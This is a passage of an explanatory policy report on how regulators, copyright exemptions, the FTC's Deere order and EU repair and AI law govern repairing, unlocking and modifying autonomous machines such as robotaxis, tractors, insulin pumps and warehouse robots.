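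Cars come under separate EU rules. In October 2015, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority rejected Volkswagen's plan for a voluntary recall over the diesel emissions scandal and ordered the company to recall about 2.4 million cars. Volkswagen had to get the authority's approval for its technical fixes before installing them, and German authorities could then take a car off the road if its owner refused the update. Requiring approval first gives an outside body a chance to find a bad fix before it reaches the public, which the usual American process does not. It is also slower, and would have been a poor way to handle the Jeep update that cut drive power on the road.

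### Injunctions

An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, can be the most precise of these powers. The FTC's settlement with Deere, for example, lists individual repair functions that the company must provide. A US federal injunction must describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so an order to "make the tractor safe" would be too vague. A judge could order a company to disable a named function by a certain date if the law gave the claimant a right to that result.

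A court can act only when somebody brings a case. It can issue a temporary order within days, but the claimant usually has to show a good chance of winning and a risk of harm that money could not repair later. Judges cannot test the machines themselves, so they depend on experts and sometimes appoint an independent monitor to check whether the company complies.

| Power | Can it require a particular behaviour? | Can it take machines out of use? |
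|---|---|---|
| NHTSA recall order | Yes, as far as the remedy requires; the manufacturer normally chooses the method | Not at once |
| California permit suspension | No, although the company may have to correct a fault to get the permit back | Yes, for driverless cars in the state |
| California permit restriction | It can forbid certain roads, speeds or weather | Yes, in the conditions it forbids |
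| FDA order | It can require a repair, replacement or refund | It can stop distribution, but a recall order cannot reach patients' own devices |
| EU market surveillance | Yes, where the law already sets the requirement | Yes |
| Injunction | Yes, if the order is specific and the law supports it | Yes |

### Can regulators trust the manufacturer's evidence?

Critics object that a regulator using these powers depends on the company it is supposed to control. The manufacturer has the logs, knows what the software was meant to do, writes the defect report and tests the remedy. The Cruise case supports the objection, because the DMV said it learned the most important fact about the crash from someone other than Cruise.

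Since 2021 a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with short deadlines for the most serious ones. Cruise's first reports under that order left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so these sums were small by comparison. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, so the power to suspend permits probably does more than the fines to encourage honest reports.

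A larger gap is that the federal order covers only crashes. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane and leaves it without hitting anything need not appear in a crash report, even if a road worker had to jump out of its way. NHTSA can ask for information about such incidents, but only after it learns of the problem from the company, the police or the public.

Outsiders are good at noticing some faults. The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars illegally passing the buses 19 times in the autumn of 2025. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software, so the district had evidence about the remedy that did not depend on Waymo. But nobody has similar cameras for freeway construction zones, and a bystander cannot see why a car made a mistake.

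Independent tests can fill part of the gap. NHTSA was able to test updated Teslas itself because Tesla sells its cars to the public. Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis, so NHTSA would need the company's cooperation or a legal demand to test one on a track. European authorities have wider powers on paper. They can buy products under a false identity, take them apart and, where necessary to check compliance, demand access to their software. For cars, each EU country must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there. That is enough to find a common fault in brakes or emissions, but is unlikely to reveal a driving mistake that occurs once in a million miles.

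The objection is therefore right about rare faults in company-run fleets, but weaker for products that a regulator can buy and test. Independent tests will never match the manufacturer's logs, so regulators should ask for more of the log data. Waymo could report every entry into a closed lane, along with the freeway miles driven, for six months after an update. NHTSA could then compare the rates before and after the update and check a sample of the incidents against police and road-crew records. Waymo would still supply most of the data, but omissions would be much easier to notice.

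## The legal right of owners to unlock, repair and modify

A regulator can make a manufacturer change a machine, but the manufacturer still writes the software. Owners who want to do the work themselves need permission to get past the firmware lock, and usually also tools and information that only the manufacturer has. In the United States, copyright law determines whether an owner may break the lock, while antitrust settlements and state repair laws determine what the manufacturer must supply.

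### Why an owner can break the law by unlocking a tractor

Buying a tractor does not give the farmer the copyright in its firmware. In 1998 Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, mainly to stop people from copying digital works such as films and music. The section prohibits circumventing, or getting past, a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work unless the rights holder permits it. Copyright protects computer programs, including firmware, so the ban can apply to a farmer who unlocks their own tractor and shares nothing. A court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Someone who circumvents a lock wilfully and for profit can go to prison.

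American courts disagree about how far section 1201 reaches. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a garage-door company sued the maker of a remote control that could open its doors. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled for the remote's maker because section 1201 covers only access that is reasonably related to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), so a farmer there who bypasses a lock without an exemption has a weak defence.

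### How a three-year exemption works

The Librarian of Congress can lift the ban for a particular class of works for three years at a time. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder non-infringing uses over the next three years.

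Renewing an exemption is easier than obtaining a new one. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round, petitioners submit a short explanation and a signed declaration that nothing material has changed. The Office then recommends renewal unless opponents offer "meaningful opposition", which requires evidence, rather than speculation, that new legal or factual developments have made the old record unreliable.

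Even so, an owner's permission is always temporary. A farmer who keeps a tractor for 15 years depends on five decisions by the Librarian, and the manufacturer can oppose renewal each time.

### What the exemptions allow for each machine

No current exemption is written specifically for autonomous machines, so an owner has to find the class that fits the machine. The classes permit different things.

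| Machine | Class that fits | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving tractor or car | Land vehicles, marine vessels and agricultural vehicles | Diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification" |
| Robot vacuum | Devices designed mainly for consumers | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
| Insulin pump | Medical devices and systems | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair |
| Factory robot | None | None |

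A farmer may therefore get past a lock to change how a tractor turns at the end of a row, but the owner of a robot vacuum may not rely on the consumer exemption to change how it plans its route. This is backwards in terms of safety, since the tractor is much more dangerous. The difference reflects what petitioners asked for and proved for each class, not a general ranking of danger.

The word "lawful" limits the vehicle exemption. The exemption's text states that it is no defence under other laws, including environmental and road-safety rules, so a pickup owner who removes the emission controls still breaks the Clean Air Act. The exemption also does not cover programs that the owner accesses through a separate subscription.

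For consumer and medical devices, the regulation defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications "and any changes to those specifications authorized for that device". The second half of this definition makes it unclear whether restoring a function that a manufacturer's update removed counts as repair. The owner could argue that this returns the device to its original specifications. The manufacturer could answer that the update changed the specifications, so undoing it is modification.

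U.S. copyright law allows an insulin pump user to do only part of what an open-source dosing system requires. The user may bypass a lock to repair the pump, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists a separate exemption for accessing the personal data that medical devices generate. Neither exemption covers changing what controls the dose. A permanent exception in section 1201 allows some circumvention to make an independently written program work with an existing one, and it might cover the connection between a phone and a pump. But its limits are uncertain, and a user might need a lawyer to apply it.

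Factory robots have no repair exemption. In the 2024 round, repair campaigners asked for one covering commercial and industrial equipment. The Register found enough evidence only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. A factory that wants to unlock a robot whose manufacturer has gone out of business has to look for another exception or take the legal risk.

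### Permission without tools

Section 1201 separately prohibits people from making, importing or selling products and services designed mainly for circumvention. A footnote in the U.S. Copyright Office notice explains that the Librarian has no power to lift this prohibition. A farmer with an exemption can therefore break a tractor's lock, but a company that sells the farmer a program for doing so may be breaking the law.

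In theory the farmer can write the program, but few farmers have the skills, and one who succeeds cannot safely publish it for neighbours with the same tractor. In 2025 a developer found a way to restore offline use to Echelon's exercise bikes, which an update had removed, and won a $20,000 bounty from repair campaigners. According to the news site 404 Media, he did not release the software because he feared liability under section 1201.

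The legal position of independent repairers is less certain. The exemptions do not require owners to do the work themselves, and companies that service hospital equipment openly rely on them. However, the ban on tools also covers any "service" designed mainly for circumvention. A workshop that mends tractors and sometimes has to bypass a lock has a good argument that its service is repair, but the argument is much weaker for one that advertises only unlocking.

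Supporters of the ban on unlocking tools say that the same program can unlock a tractor for its owner or for a thief, and that nobody can control who uses it once it is published. This is a fair objection to unrestricted distribution, but it is less convincing against a licensed repairer who checks ownership first. Congress, but not the Copyright Office, could write an exception for that case.

### The 2027 cycle

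The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, and the Copyright Office is preparing their replacements, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office received 43 renewal petitions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair. An investment newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), reports that the vehicle exemption is on the renewal list despite concerns from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers.

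The Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. It grouped these and the contested medical renewal into ten classes for public comment. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The Office will then hold hearings.

Gayed mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none specifically for autonomous machines. A change that would affect them is most likely to come in the repair class, Class 8. One of its subclasses, 8(b), covers medical devices.

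### Why medical device repair is contested

Two trade associations of device manufacturers had already challenged the medical exemption in court. On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exemption in a decision reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026).

The case turned on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The court reviewed how the Librarian had applied the four statutory factors:

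- *Purpose of the use.* A repairer uses the software to restore a broken device, whereas the manufacturer wrote it to run a working one. The court accepted that this gave the software a new purpose, even though repairers charge for their labour.
- *Nature of the work.* Device software is functional rather than expressive, which favours fair use. Both sides agreed on this.
- *Amount used.* Repairers copy only what the repair requires.
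- *Effect on the market.* Repairers do not keep copies or sell a competing program.

The manufacturers argued that the software's main purpose was repair and maintenance, which would make the repairers' use much the same as the original use. The court said they had cited no evidence for this in the Librarian's record. It was reviewing whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, not deciding an infringement claim, so its judgment does not make every repair fair use.

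Gayed reports that AdvaMed, one of the associations that had sued, has since given the Copyright Office sworn statements from device executives. AdvaMed argues that the software for servicing a device is a separate work from the software that operates it, with its own locks, and that manufacturers sell licences for it. If that is right, a repairer who gets past the lock on the servicing software uses it for its intended purpose and may deprive the manufacturer of a licence sale. The first and fourth factors would then be less favourable to repairers.

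The Copyright Office decided that this evidence might make its earlier record unreliable. It has not accepted the argument, but supporters of the exemption now have to prove their case again. Trimedx, a company that services hospital equipment, told the Office that because of locks, it had to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and leaving a device out of use. The current exemption stays in force until October 2027 either way.

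### What Deere has to supply

An exemption leaves the farmer to get past the lock alone. The FTC's July 2026 order against Deere instead makes the manufacturer supply working tools. Appendix A of the order, as filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, lists 27 functions. Besides clearing fault codes and reprogramming parts, they include:

- running tests to confirm that a repair has worked;
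- replacing controllers and engines;
- reinstalling the machine's embedded software and updating it wirelessly;
- calibrating settings to factory specifications;
- disabling and resetting electronic locks where a repair requires it;
- searching manuals and the troubleshooting advice that Deere gives its dealers.

The list in Appendix A is a minimum. Deere must also supply anything else a machine needs to work to factory specifications, so it cannot avoid the order by moving an essential step into an unlisted tool.

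The same test limits what farmers can demand. Suppose a steering controller fails on a self-driving tractor. The farmer buys a replacement, uses Deere's tool to install version 8 of Deere's firmware, registers the part and calibrates the steering. The tractor turns exactly as it did before. The order entitles the farmer to do all of this without a visit from a dealer.

Now suppose the farmer plans to write a program that lets the tractor make wider turns on soft ground than version 8 allows. The tractor already works to factory specifications, so the farmer is entitled to nothing more under the test. Deere does not have to hand over source code, explain how the steering firmware works or sign the farmer's program with its key. It only has to help disable a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Appendix A does mention guidance useful for an "upgrade", but the right to read that guidance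 does not include Deere's help in writing new software.

The section 1201 exemption may still cover a wider turn, since this could well be a lawful modification of a vehicle. But the order provides the means only for repair, so the farmer would have to defeat the firmware lock without Deere's help and without a tool that anyone may safely sell. An ordinary owner can therefore repair a Deere tractor in practice, but has little more than a theoretical right to modify its firmware.

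### What counts as a fair price

Deere may charge for its tools, by sale, licence or subscription, on "fair and reasonable terms". The order sets no maximum price and instead lists seven factors:

- the net price that a Deere dealer pays for something similar, after discounts and rebates;
- what the item costs Deere to prepare, maintain and distribute;
- what other manufacturers of farm machinery charge;
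- what owners and independent repairers can afford;
- how Deere distributes the item;
- how much people use it;
- inflation.

These factors can conflict. Suppose a dealer pays $2,000 a year for a tool and uses it on 200 tractors, or $10 per tractor. A farmer with two tractors who paid the same price would pay $1,000 per tractor. The dealer's price supports charging the farmer $2,000, but affordability and amount of use support a much lower price. The order does not weight the factors, so the FTC or a court would have to decide.

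Ferguson argues that the affordability factor stops Deere from offering tools at prices buyers can't afford. The FTC could certainly cite the factor if Deere did so. A price formula would have been more predictable, though it might not have suited new tools introduced over ten years. Deere must at least explain to the FTC how it set its prices, and report the price and terms of every sale.

### Deadlines, the ten-year term and the missing signature

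Most functions were due from the date of the order. Reprogramming for certain older planters and air seeders was due by 1 August 2026. Several more functions are due by 31 December 2026, including the rest of the troubleshooting advice and offline reprogramming, which will matter to a farmer whose tractor fails in a field without a signal. Some functions for engines from the unnamed supplier are due only 90 days after the supplier approves, and the order sets no date for that approval.

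Once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have access to a new repair tool, Deere must offer it to owners and independent repairers. Ferguson explains that a tool used this widely is no longer an experiment. The threshold is reasonable for genuine trials, but it could let Deere limit a better tool to 45% of its dealers for years. Farmers could reply that the general duty to supply necessary functions still applies, an argument that would be strongest where no other tool could finish the repair.

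The order lasts ten years from the day the court enters it. A tractor sold in the order's eighth year will probably still be working long after the order ends. The FTC and the states can ask for an extension if Deere violates the order, and they can sue over a violation for up to four years after the order expires.

In the copy filed on 8 July, the spaces for the judge's signature and the date are blank, and it is unclear whether he has since signed. Deere has promised to comply in the meantime, so farmers need not wait for the tools. But the ten-year term and the deadlines for writing to farmers and for Deere's first compliance report do not start until the judge enters the order. The court also cannot hold Deere in contempt of an order it has not made.

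### The $99 million class settlement

The FTC's order does not compensate farmers for past repairs. It requires Deere to pay the five states $1 million towards their costs, and it expressly leaves private claims unaffected, including a class action that farmers had brought in the same court.

Deere agreed to settle that class action with a $99 million fund for farmers who paid its dealers for repairs. It has reportedly also promised access to repair tools for ten years, so both settlements cover future repairs. The FTC and the states can take Deere back to court under the order, while enforcing a class settlement normally falls to the farmers and their lawyers.

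The main criticism of the class settlement is that it is too small. In 2023 US PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair rights, estimated that repair restrictions across all manufacturers cost American farmers $1.2 billion a year in higher repair bills, plus $3 billion in lost working time. If Deere accounted for only a third of the higher bills, the $99 million settlement would cover about three months of them before lawyers' fees, though the claims go back years.

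The farmers might have lost at trial or waited years for an appeal, so some discount was reasonable. For a farmer who plans to keep farming, the tools are probably worth more than the money. Someone who paid large repair bills and has since sold the farm doesn't benefit from the tools and has the strongest reason to complain.

### Licence terms

A manufacturer can also restrict owners by contract. In 2016 Deere issued a licence for its embedded software that prohibited owners from modifying the software or bypassing its locks. Deere treated starting the tractor as accepting the licence. An exemption from section 1201 does not cancel such a contract, so an owner who lawfully breaks the lock may still breach the licence, and the manufacturer might respond by ending online services.

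The licence can also weaken the owner's position under copyright law. Section 117 of the US Copyright Act lets the "owner of a copy" of a program adapt it where this is an essential step in using it with a machine. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a customer was only a licensee because the software company's terms described the transaction as a licence, restricted resale and limited how the customer could use the program. By that reasoning, a farmer who owns a tractor may not own the copy of the software inside it, and so may not be able to rely on section 117.

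The FTC's order does not remove this problem. Under the order, a licence or subscription for Deere's repair tools need not include ownership of any of Deere's intellectual property. The order does help owners who want to repair their tractors, because terms that made the tools useless would hardly be fair and reasonable, but it gives no such protection to owners who want to modify them.

### State repair laws

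State repair laws reduce the need to break locks by requiring manufacturers to supply parts, tools and instructions. The laws differ widely in which machines they cover.

| Machine | Example | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors and other farm machinery | Colorado, since January 2024 | Does not permit disabling safety systems or breaking emissions rules |
| Household electronics, including many robot vacuums | Minnesota, since July 2024; Oregon, since January 2025 | Both exclude cars, farm machinery and medical devices |
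| Cars | Massachusetts, with a law of 2012 that voters extended in 2020 | Covers repair information and data, not redesign of the car's software |
| Powered wheelchairs | Colorado, since January 2023 | Does not extend to insulin pumps or most other medical devices |
| Factory robots | Usually none | Most laws cover consumer products or exclude industrial equipment |

New York's repair law for digital electronics excludes home appliances, so the owner of a robot vacuum may have fewer rights there than in Oregon. Oregon also prohibits manufacturers of newer consumer devices from using parts pairing to block working replacement parts.

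A state cannot lift the federal ban on circumvention, but it can require a manufacturer to provide an authorised way past the lock. An owner who uses it is not circumventing the lock. For most people, this makes the state laws more useful than an exemption. However, these laws generally cover only repair, so they help an owner who wants to change how the machine behaves no more than the Deere order does.

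### Software, repairs and data in the European Union

The EU's software directive, Directive 2009/24/EC, gives the lawful buyer of a program several rights that do not need renewing every three years. The buyer may use the program for its intended purpose, correct errors, study how it works while running it, and decompile it where that is essential to make another program work with it. A contract cannot take away the last two rights. Under *Top System*, which featured in the dispute over Newag's trains, a contract may regulate how the buyer corrects errors but may not forbid correction completely.

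The directive allows error correction, which is close to repair, but gives no general right to modify. A farmer whose steering firmware crashes has a good claim to fix it, while one who just prefers wider turns has no error to correct. The directive also requires EU countries to act against people who trade in tools whose only purpose is unauthorised circumvention. This is narrower than the American rule, which covers tools designed mainly for that purpose.

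The Right to Repair Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/1799) has applied since 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers to repair listed products for consumers, free of charge or at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has ended. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property. If courts treated any copyright in firmware as a sufficient reason, manufacturers could still obstruct many repairs.

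The directive's list includes washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners, but it defines vacuum cleaners using a 2013 regulation that excludes robot vacuums. It also omits tractors, cars and factory robots. The directive is therefore more useful as a model for other laws than as a source of rights for owners of most fixed-purpose autonomous machines today.

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, covers far more machines. Since 12 September 2025, the user of a connected product, whether a business or a consumer, has been able to demand any data the product generates that the manufacturer can readily obtain, and to have the manufacturer send that data to someone else. The owner of a factory robot could have its motor temperatures sent to an independent repairer, who might notice a failing bearing before the robot stops.

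The Act lets the repairer read the robot's data but gives no right to send it commands or install software on it. The manufacturer can also limit access to the data where sharing would undermine the product's security and seriously endanger people, and in exceptional cases it can refuse to disclose trade secrets. The nearest American equivalent, an exemption for data from vehicles and vessels, lets owners break a lock to reach the data but does not require the manufacturer to provide it.

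### Canada's permanent exceptions

Canada added two exceptions to its Copyright Act in November 2024. One lets people get past a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. The other lets them do so to make a program work with other programs or devices. Unlike the American exemptions, neither expires after three years, so Canadian farmers do not depend on repeated petitions.

Canada's repair exception doesn't oblige manufacturers to help. Critics also object that it keeps the ban on supplying circumvention tools, which creates the same problem as in the United States. Canada gives owners more secure permission, but the Deere order will probably do more for a farmer who urgently needs to replace a controller.

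### Safety, security and emissions

Manufacturers' case against wider access is strongest for medical devices, because a badly calibrated infusion pump can kill a patient who has no idea who last repaired it. AdvaMed has described independent repairers as "unauthorized and unregulated" companies that hack into life-saving equipment. According to TechNation, a trade magazine for medical equipment technicians, opponents of the exemption argued in the previous rulemaking that the FDA neither regulates nor monitors independent servicers.

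There is little evidence that independent repair is more dangerous. In a 2018 report to Congress, the FDA found too little evidence to conclude that third-party servicing of medical devices was causing a widespread safety problem, and said that many independent companies did good work. The evidence is limited partly because failures are poorly reported, so it does not prove that the risk is small. Registering repairers and requiring them to report failures would be a better response. Repairers can also point out that patients may be harmed when a device is out of use for weeks, waiting for the manufacturer's technician.

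The security argument is that every extra way into a machine is also open to attackers. In June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers not to comply with the Massachusetts data law, because remote access could let a criminal command a car's steering or brakes. Two months later it accepted that carmakers could reduce this risk and still comply by giving access over a short-range wireless connection, which requires a repairer to be near the car.

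A manufacturer can also provide repair tools without giving away its signing key. A farmer who reinstalls Deere's firmware installs a file that Deere has already signed, and Appendix A provides for checks on who is using the tool. Someone with a stolen account could misuse the tool to disable an immobiliser, so Deere has good reason to verify users and keep records, but not to reserve this function for dealers, because criminals can steal dealers' accounts too.

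Emissions are the clearest case for limiting an owner's right to modify a machine, because so many pickup owners have removed their exhaust controls. But that does not justify stopping farmers from lifting limp mode for a repair. In February 2026 the EPA confirmed in guidance that the Clean Air Act allows temporary overrides for repairs, which undercut the claim that environmental law required manufacturers to withhold this ability from farmers.

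All three arguments are stronger against modification than against repair. A correctly repaired tractor does what its manufacturer designed and tested it to do, whoever did the work, so the main concern is the repairer's competence. A modified tractor may do something nobody has tested, which can justify requiring an independent test before a tractor with a modified steering program is used near other people.

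## When a modified machine needs new approval

Even if an owner is legally allowed to bypass a firmware lock, somebody has to assess the machine again after a large enough change, because the original approval covered the manufacturer's software.

### Why approval covers a design

A company that sells 5,000 identical warehouse robots assesses one design, tests a few examples and makes sure the factory builds the rest to match. In the European Union, showing that a product meets the safety rules is called a conformity assessment. For most machinery, the manufacturer does this itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For some riskier products, an independent body has to take part.

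Software is part of a machine's design, so changing it can invalidate the tests behind an approval. If tests showed that a robot stops within 1.2 metres, and new firmware lets it travel faster, that result no longer applies. But a fresh assessment after every change would delay security fixes, so the law needs a threshold for when one is required. For cars and tractors, UN Regulation 156 makes the manufacturer check whether each update affects anything that the approval covers.

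The threshold can influence how people make a change, as it did when Dragon Sector unlocked the Newag trains without altering their program.

### The Machinery Regulation's test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers factory and warehouse robots but not cars, tractors or most household appliances. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The 2006 directive it replaces does not define substantial modification.

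Under the Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if all of these are true:

1. Somebody makes it after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. It is physical or digital, so new firmware can count.
3. It is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
4. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
5. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

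The fifth condition makes the test narrow. If an owner installs software that makes a robot worse at recognising people, the risk increases, but the remedy is better software rather than a guard or a stronger frame. The definition, read literally, might therefore not cover this change. A court could read "protective devices" more broadly, since a safety component can consist of software elsewhere in the Regulation.

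The third condition is also unclear, because the Regulation does not state when the manufacturer must have foreseen the change. A manufacturer could argue that it "planned" every update its own engineers wrote. That reading would exempt manufacturers from the test almost completely, so it makes more sense to require that the original risk assessment covered the change.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, except a non-professional user who modifies their own machine for their own use, such as a hobbyist with a robot arm. A warehouse company does not qualify for this exception. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance, even if the modification requires no new guard.

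The modifier must assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies, and keep the records for at least ten years. If the machine is part of a larger assembly, these duties apply only to the machines whose safety the change affects, and the risk assessment must show which machines those are. A company that speeds up one robot on a production line therefore does not have to reassess a packing machine whose safety is unaffected.

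The modifier can assess a machine without an independent body if the machine is outside the Regulation's list of riskier categories. Systems that use machine learning with evolving behaviour to perform safety functions are on the list and need an independent body. Even a self-assessment may be difficult for an owner, who rarely has the source code or the original test results. The article on modifiers does not require the original manufacturer to supply them.

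### The AI Act's wider test

The EU AI Act defines substantial modification differently. The change must come after the AI system has gone on sale or into use, and the provider (the company responsible for the system) must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

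The AI Act's wording specifies when the provider must have foreseen the change, and it does not depend on whether the machine needs a new guard. Software that became worse at recognising people could meet the test because it no longer met the Act's accuracy requirements. *Recital 128* of the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the European Commission, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

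Under the AI Act, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as the business using it, becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change, so the modifier gets more help than under the Machinery Regulation. An amendment of July 2026 made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

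Some systems keep learning after delivery. The resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original conformity assessment. For example, the provider of an insulin dosing system could specify that the system will adapt to each wearer within a fixed range of doses.

The *Modification Threshold Framework*, a set of compliance recommendations, notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold and suggests that companies set their own. One of its suggested starting points is a change of more than 0.03 in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). That figure has no legal force, and companies that choose their own thresholds have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

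### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some recruitment systems. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one.

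The omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. High-risk AI in Section B products is subject only to the Act's rule for classifying it as high-risk, a rule on real-world testing and some general provisions. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, robot manufacturers should therefore not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

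The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's safety annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and incident reporting. The Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's rules on modifiers or its definition of substantial modification, and it can use this power only to amend the annex. A modified robot will therefore still need a new assessment only when it meets the Machinery Regulation's narrower test.

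This simplifies the law for manufacturers but leaves a gap. Many dangerous changes to a learned system affect how it perceives or decides, which is where the machinery test is weakest. Lawmakers could close the gap by treating a change as substantial if it undermines any of the new AI requirements.

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act's own test will apply to an insulin pump with high-risk dosing software. However, if the manufacturer sold the first unit of a model before the high-risk duties began, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. This exception means manufacturers do not have to reassess every existing product, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old ones.

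### A faster warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot weighs 600 kg with its load, and somebody raises its speed limit from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s. Its kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed:

½ × 600 × 1.5² = 675 joules

½ × 600 × 2.5² = 1,875 joules

If a modification raises a robot's speed from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s, its kinetic energy rises by a factor of 2.78. With braking of 1.5 m/s², the braking distance rises by the same factor, from 0.75 to 2.08 metres. If the robot also takes 0.3 seconds to react, the total stopping distance rises from 1.20 to 2.83 metres.

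Whether this requires new protection depends on the robot. If its laser scanner can detect objects only 2 metres ahead, the robot needs a better scanner connected to the safety controller, and the fifth condition is met. If the scanner can already detect objects 4 metres ahead, the owner only has to enlarge the zone in which a detected object stops the robot. This change is essential for safety, but it does not add a protective device.

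The robot may also tip over. On a bend with a radius of 2 metres, the higher speed raises its sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) from 1.1 to 3.1 m/s². If its wheels are 0.7 metres apart and its centre of gravity is 1.2 metres high, it starts to tip at about 2.9 m/s², so it is stable only at the old speed. It therefore needs an additional measure, such as a lower speed limit on bends, and that need meets the fifth condition even if the scanner is good enough.

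The table assumes that the robot does not already slow down for bends, unless the manufacturer planned for the higher speed.

| | Manufacturer planned the change | Warehouse company makes the change | Company uses a setting within the approved range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the manufacturer foresee it? | Yes, and it assessed the robot at 2.5 m/s | No | Yes, the instructions allow up to 2.5 m/s |
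| Does it need further protection? | No, the design already includes it | Yes, at least on bends | No, if the company follows the instructions |
| Is it a substantial modification? | No | Yes | No |
| What must happen next? | The manufacturer installs the update it assessed | The company assesses the robot and declares that it complies | The company meets any conditions for the higher speed |

The robot travels at the same speed in every case. The difference is whether somebody checked it at that speed beforehand.

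An approved setting can have conditions. For example, the instructions may allow 2.5 m/s only in aisles that are closed to people. A company that selects that speed but leaves the aisles open has gone beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, even though it changed only a permitted setting.

If the robot already slowed down for bends and its scanner had enough range, the company's change would probably not be a substantial modification, even if the company forgot to enlarge the scanner's stopping zone. The robot would then be dangerous, but the test depends on what protection the change requires, not on whether the company provides it. The company would still have to protect its staff under workplace safety law.

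Before the omnibus, the AI Act could also have applied if the robot used high-risk AI to detect people. The company's change would have met its test if the higher speed left the AI too little time to detect people reliably, even if the robot needed no new equipment.

### Servicing and remanufacturing

In the United States, the FDA distinguishes repairing a medical device from modifying it by the result of the work. The FDA's guidance *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) defines servicing as work that returns a device to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, and remanufacturing as work that significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use. The classification does not depend on what a company calls itself, and the same workshop can do both kinds of work. The guidance is not legally binding, but the regulations it explains are.

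One of the FDA's examples resembles the case of the warehouse robot. A technician who cannot find an identical motor for a powered wheelchair fits one of the same size with a higher top speed. The FDA classes this as remanufacturing because the wheelchair can now go faster than intended, and its controller and software may not work properly with the new motor. The change counts as remanufacturing whether or not the wheelchair needs a new guard.

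By contrast, replacing an infusion pump's bent door with another company's door is probably servicing, even if the new door is made of a stiffer material, as long as it fits and tests show that the pump still delivers fluid accurately.

For hardware, the FDA recommends an assessment of how likely a change is to cause harm. It does not recommend this method for software, because traditional statistics cannot establish how likely software is to fail. Instead, it lists software activities that are probably not remanufacturing. They include:

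- installing the manufacturer's updates;
- reinstalling its software to restore the original specifications;
- reverting to a previous configuration;
- running hardware diagnostics;
- switching wireless connections on or off as the manufacturer intended.

Most other software changes are likely to be remanufacturing. The FDA's examples include moving a device from Windows to Linux and adding a function that lets a customer service technician control it remotely. A company that believes its change is insignificant has to document why.

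The item about previous configurations could help a hospital undo an unwanted update, although a version counter may stop the device from accepting the old software.

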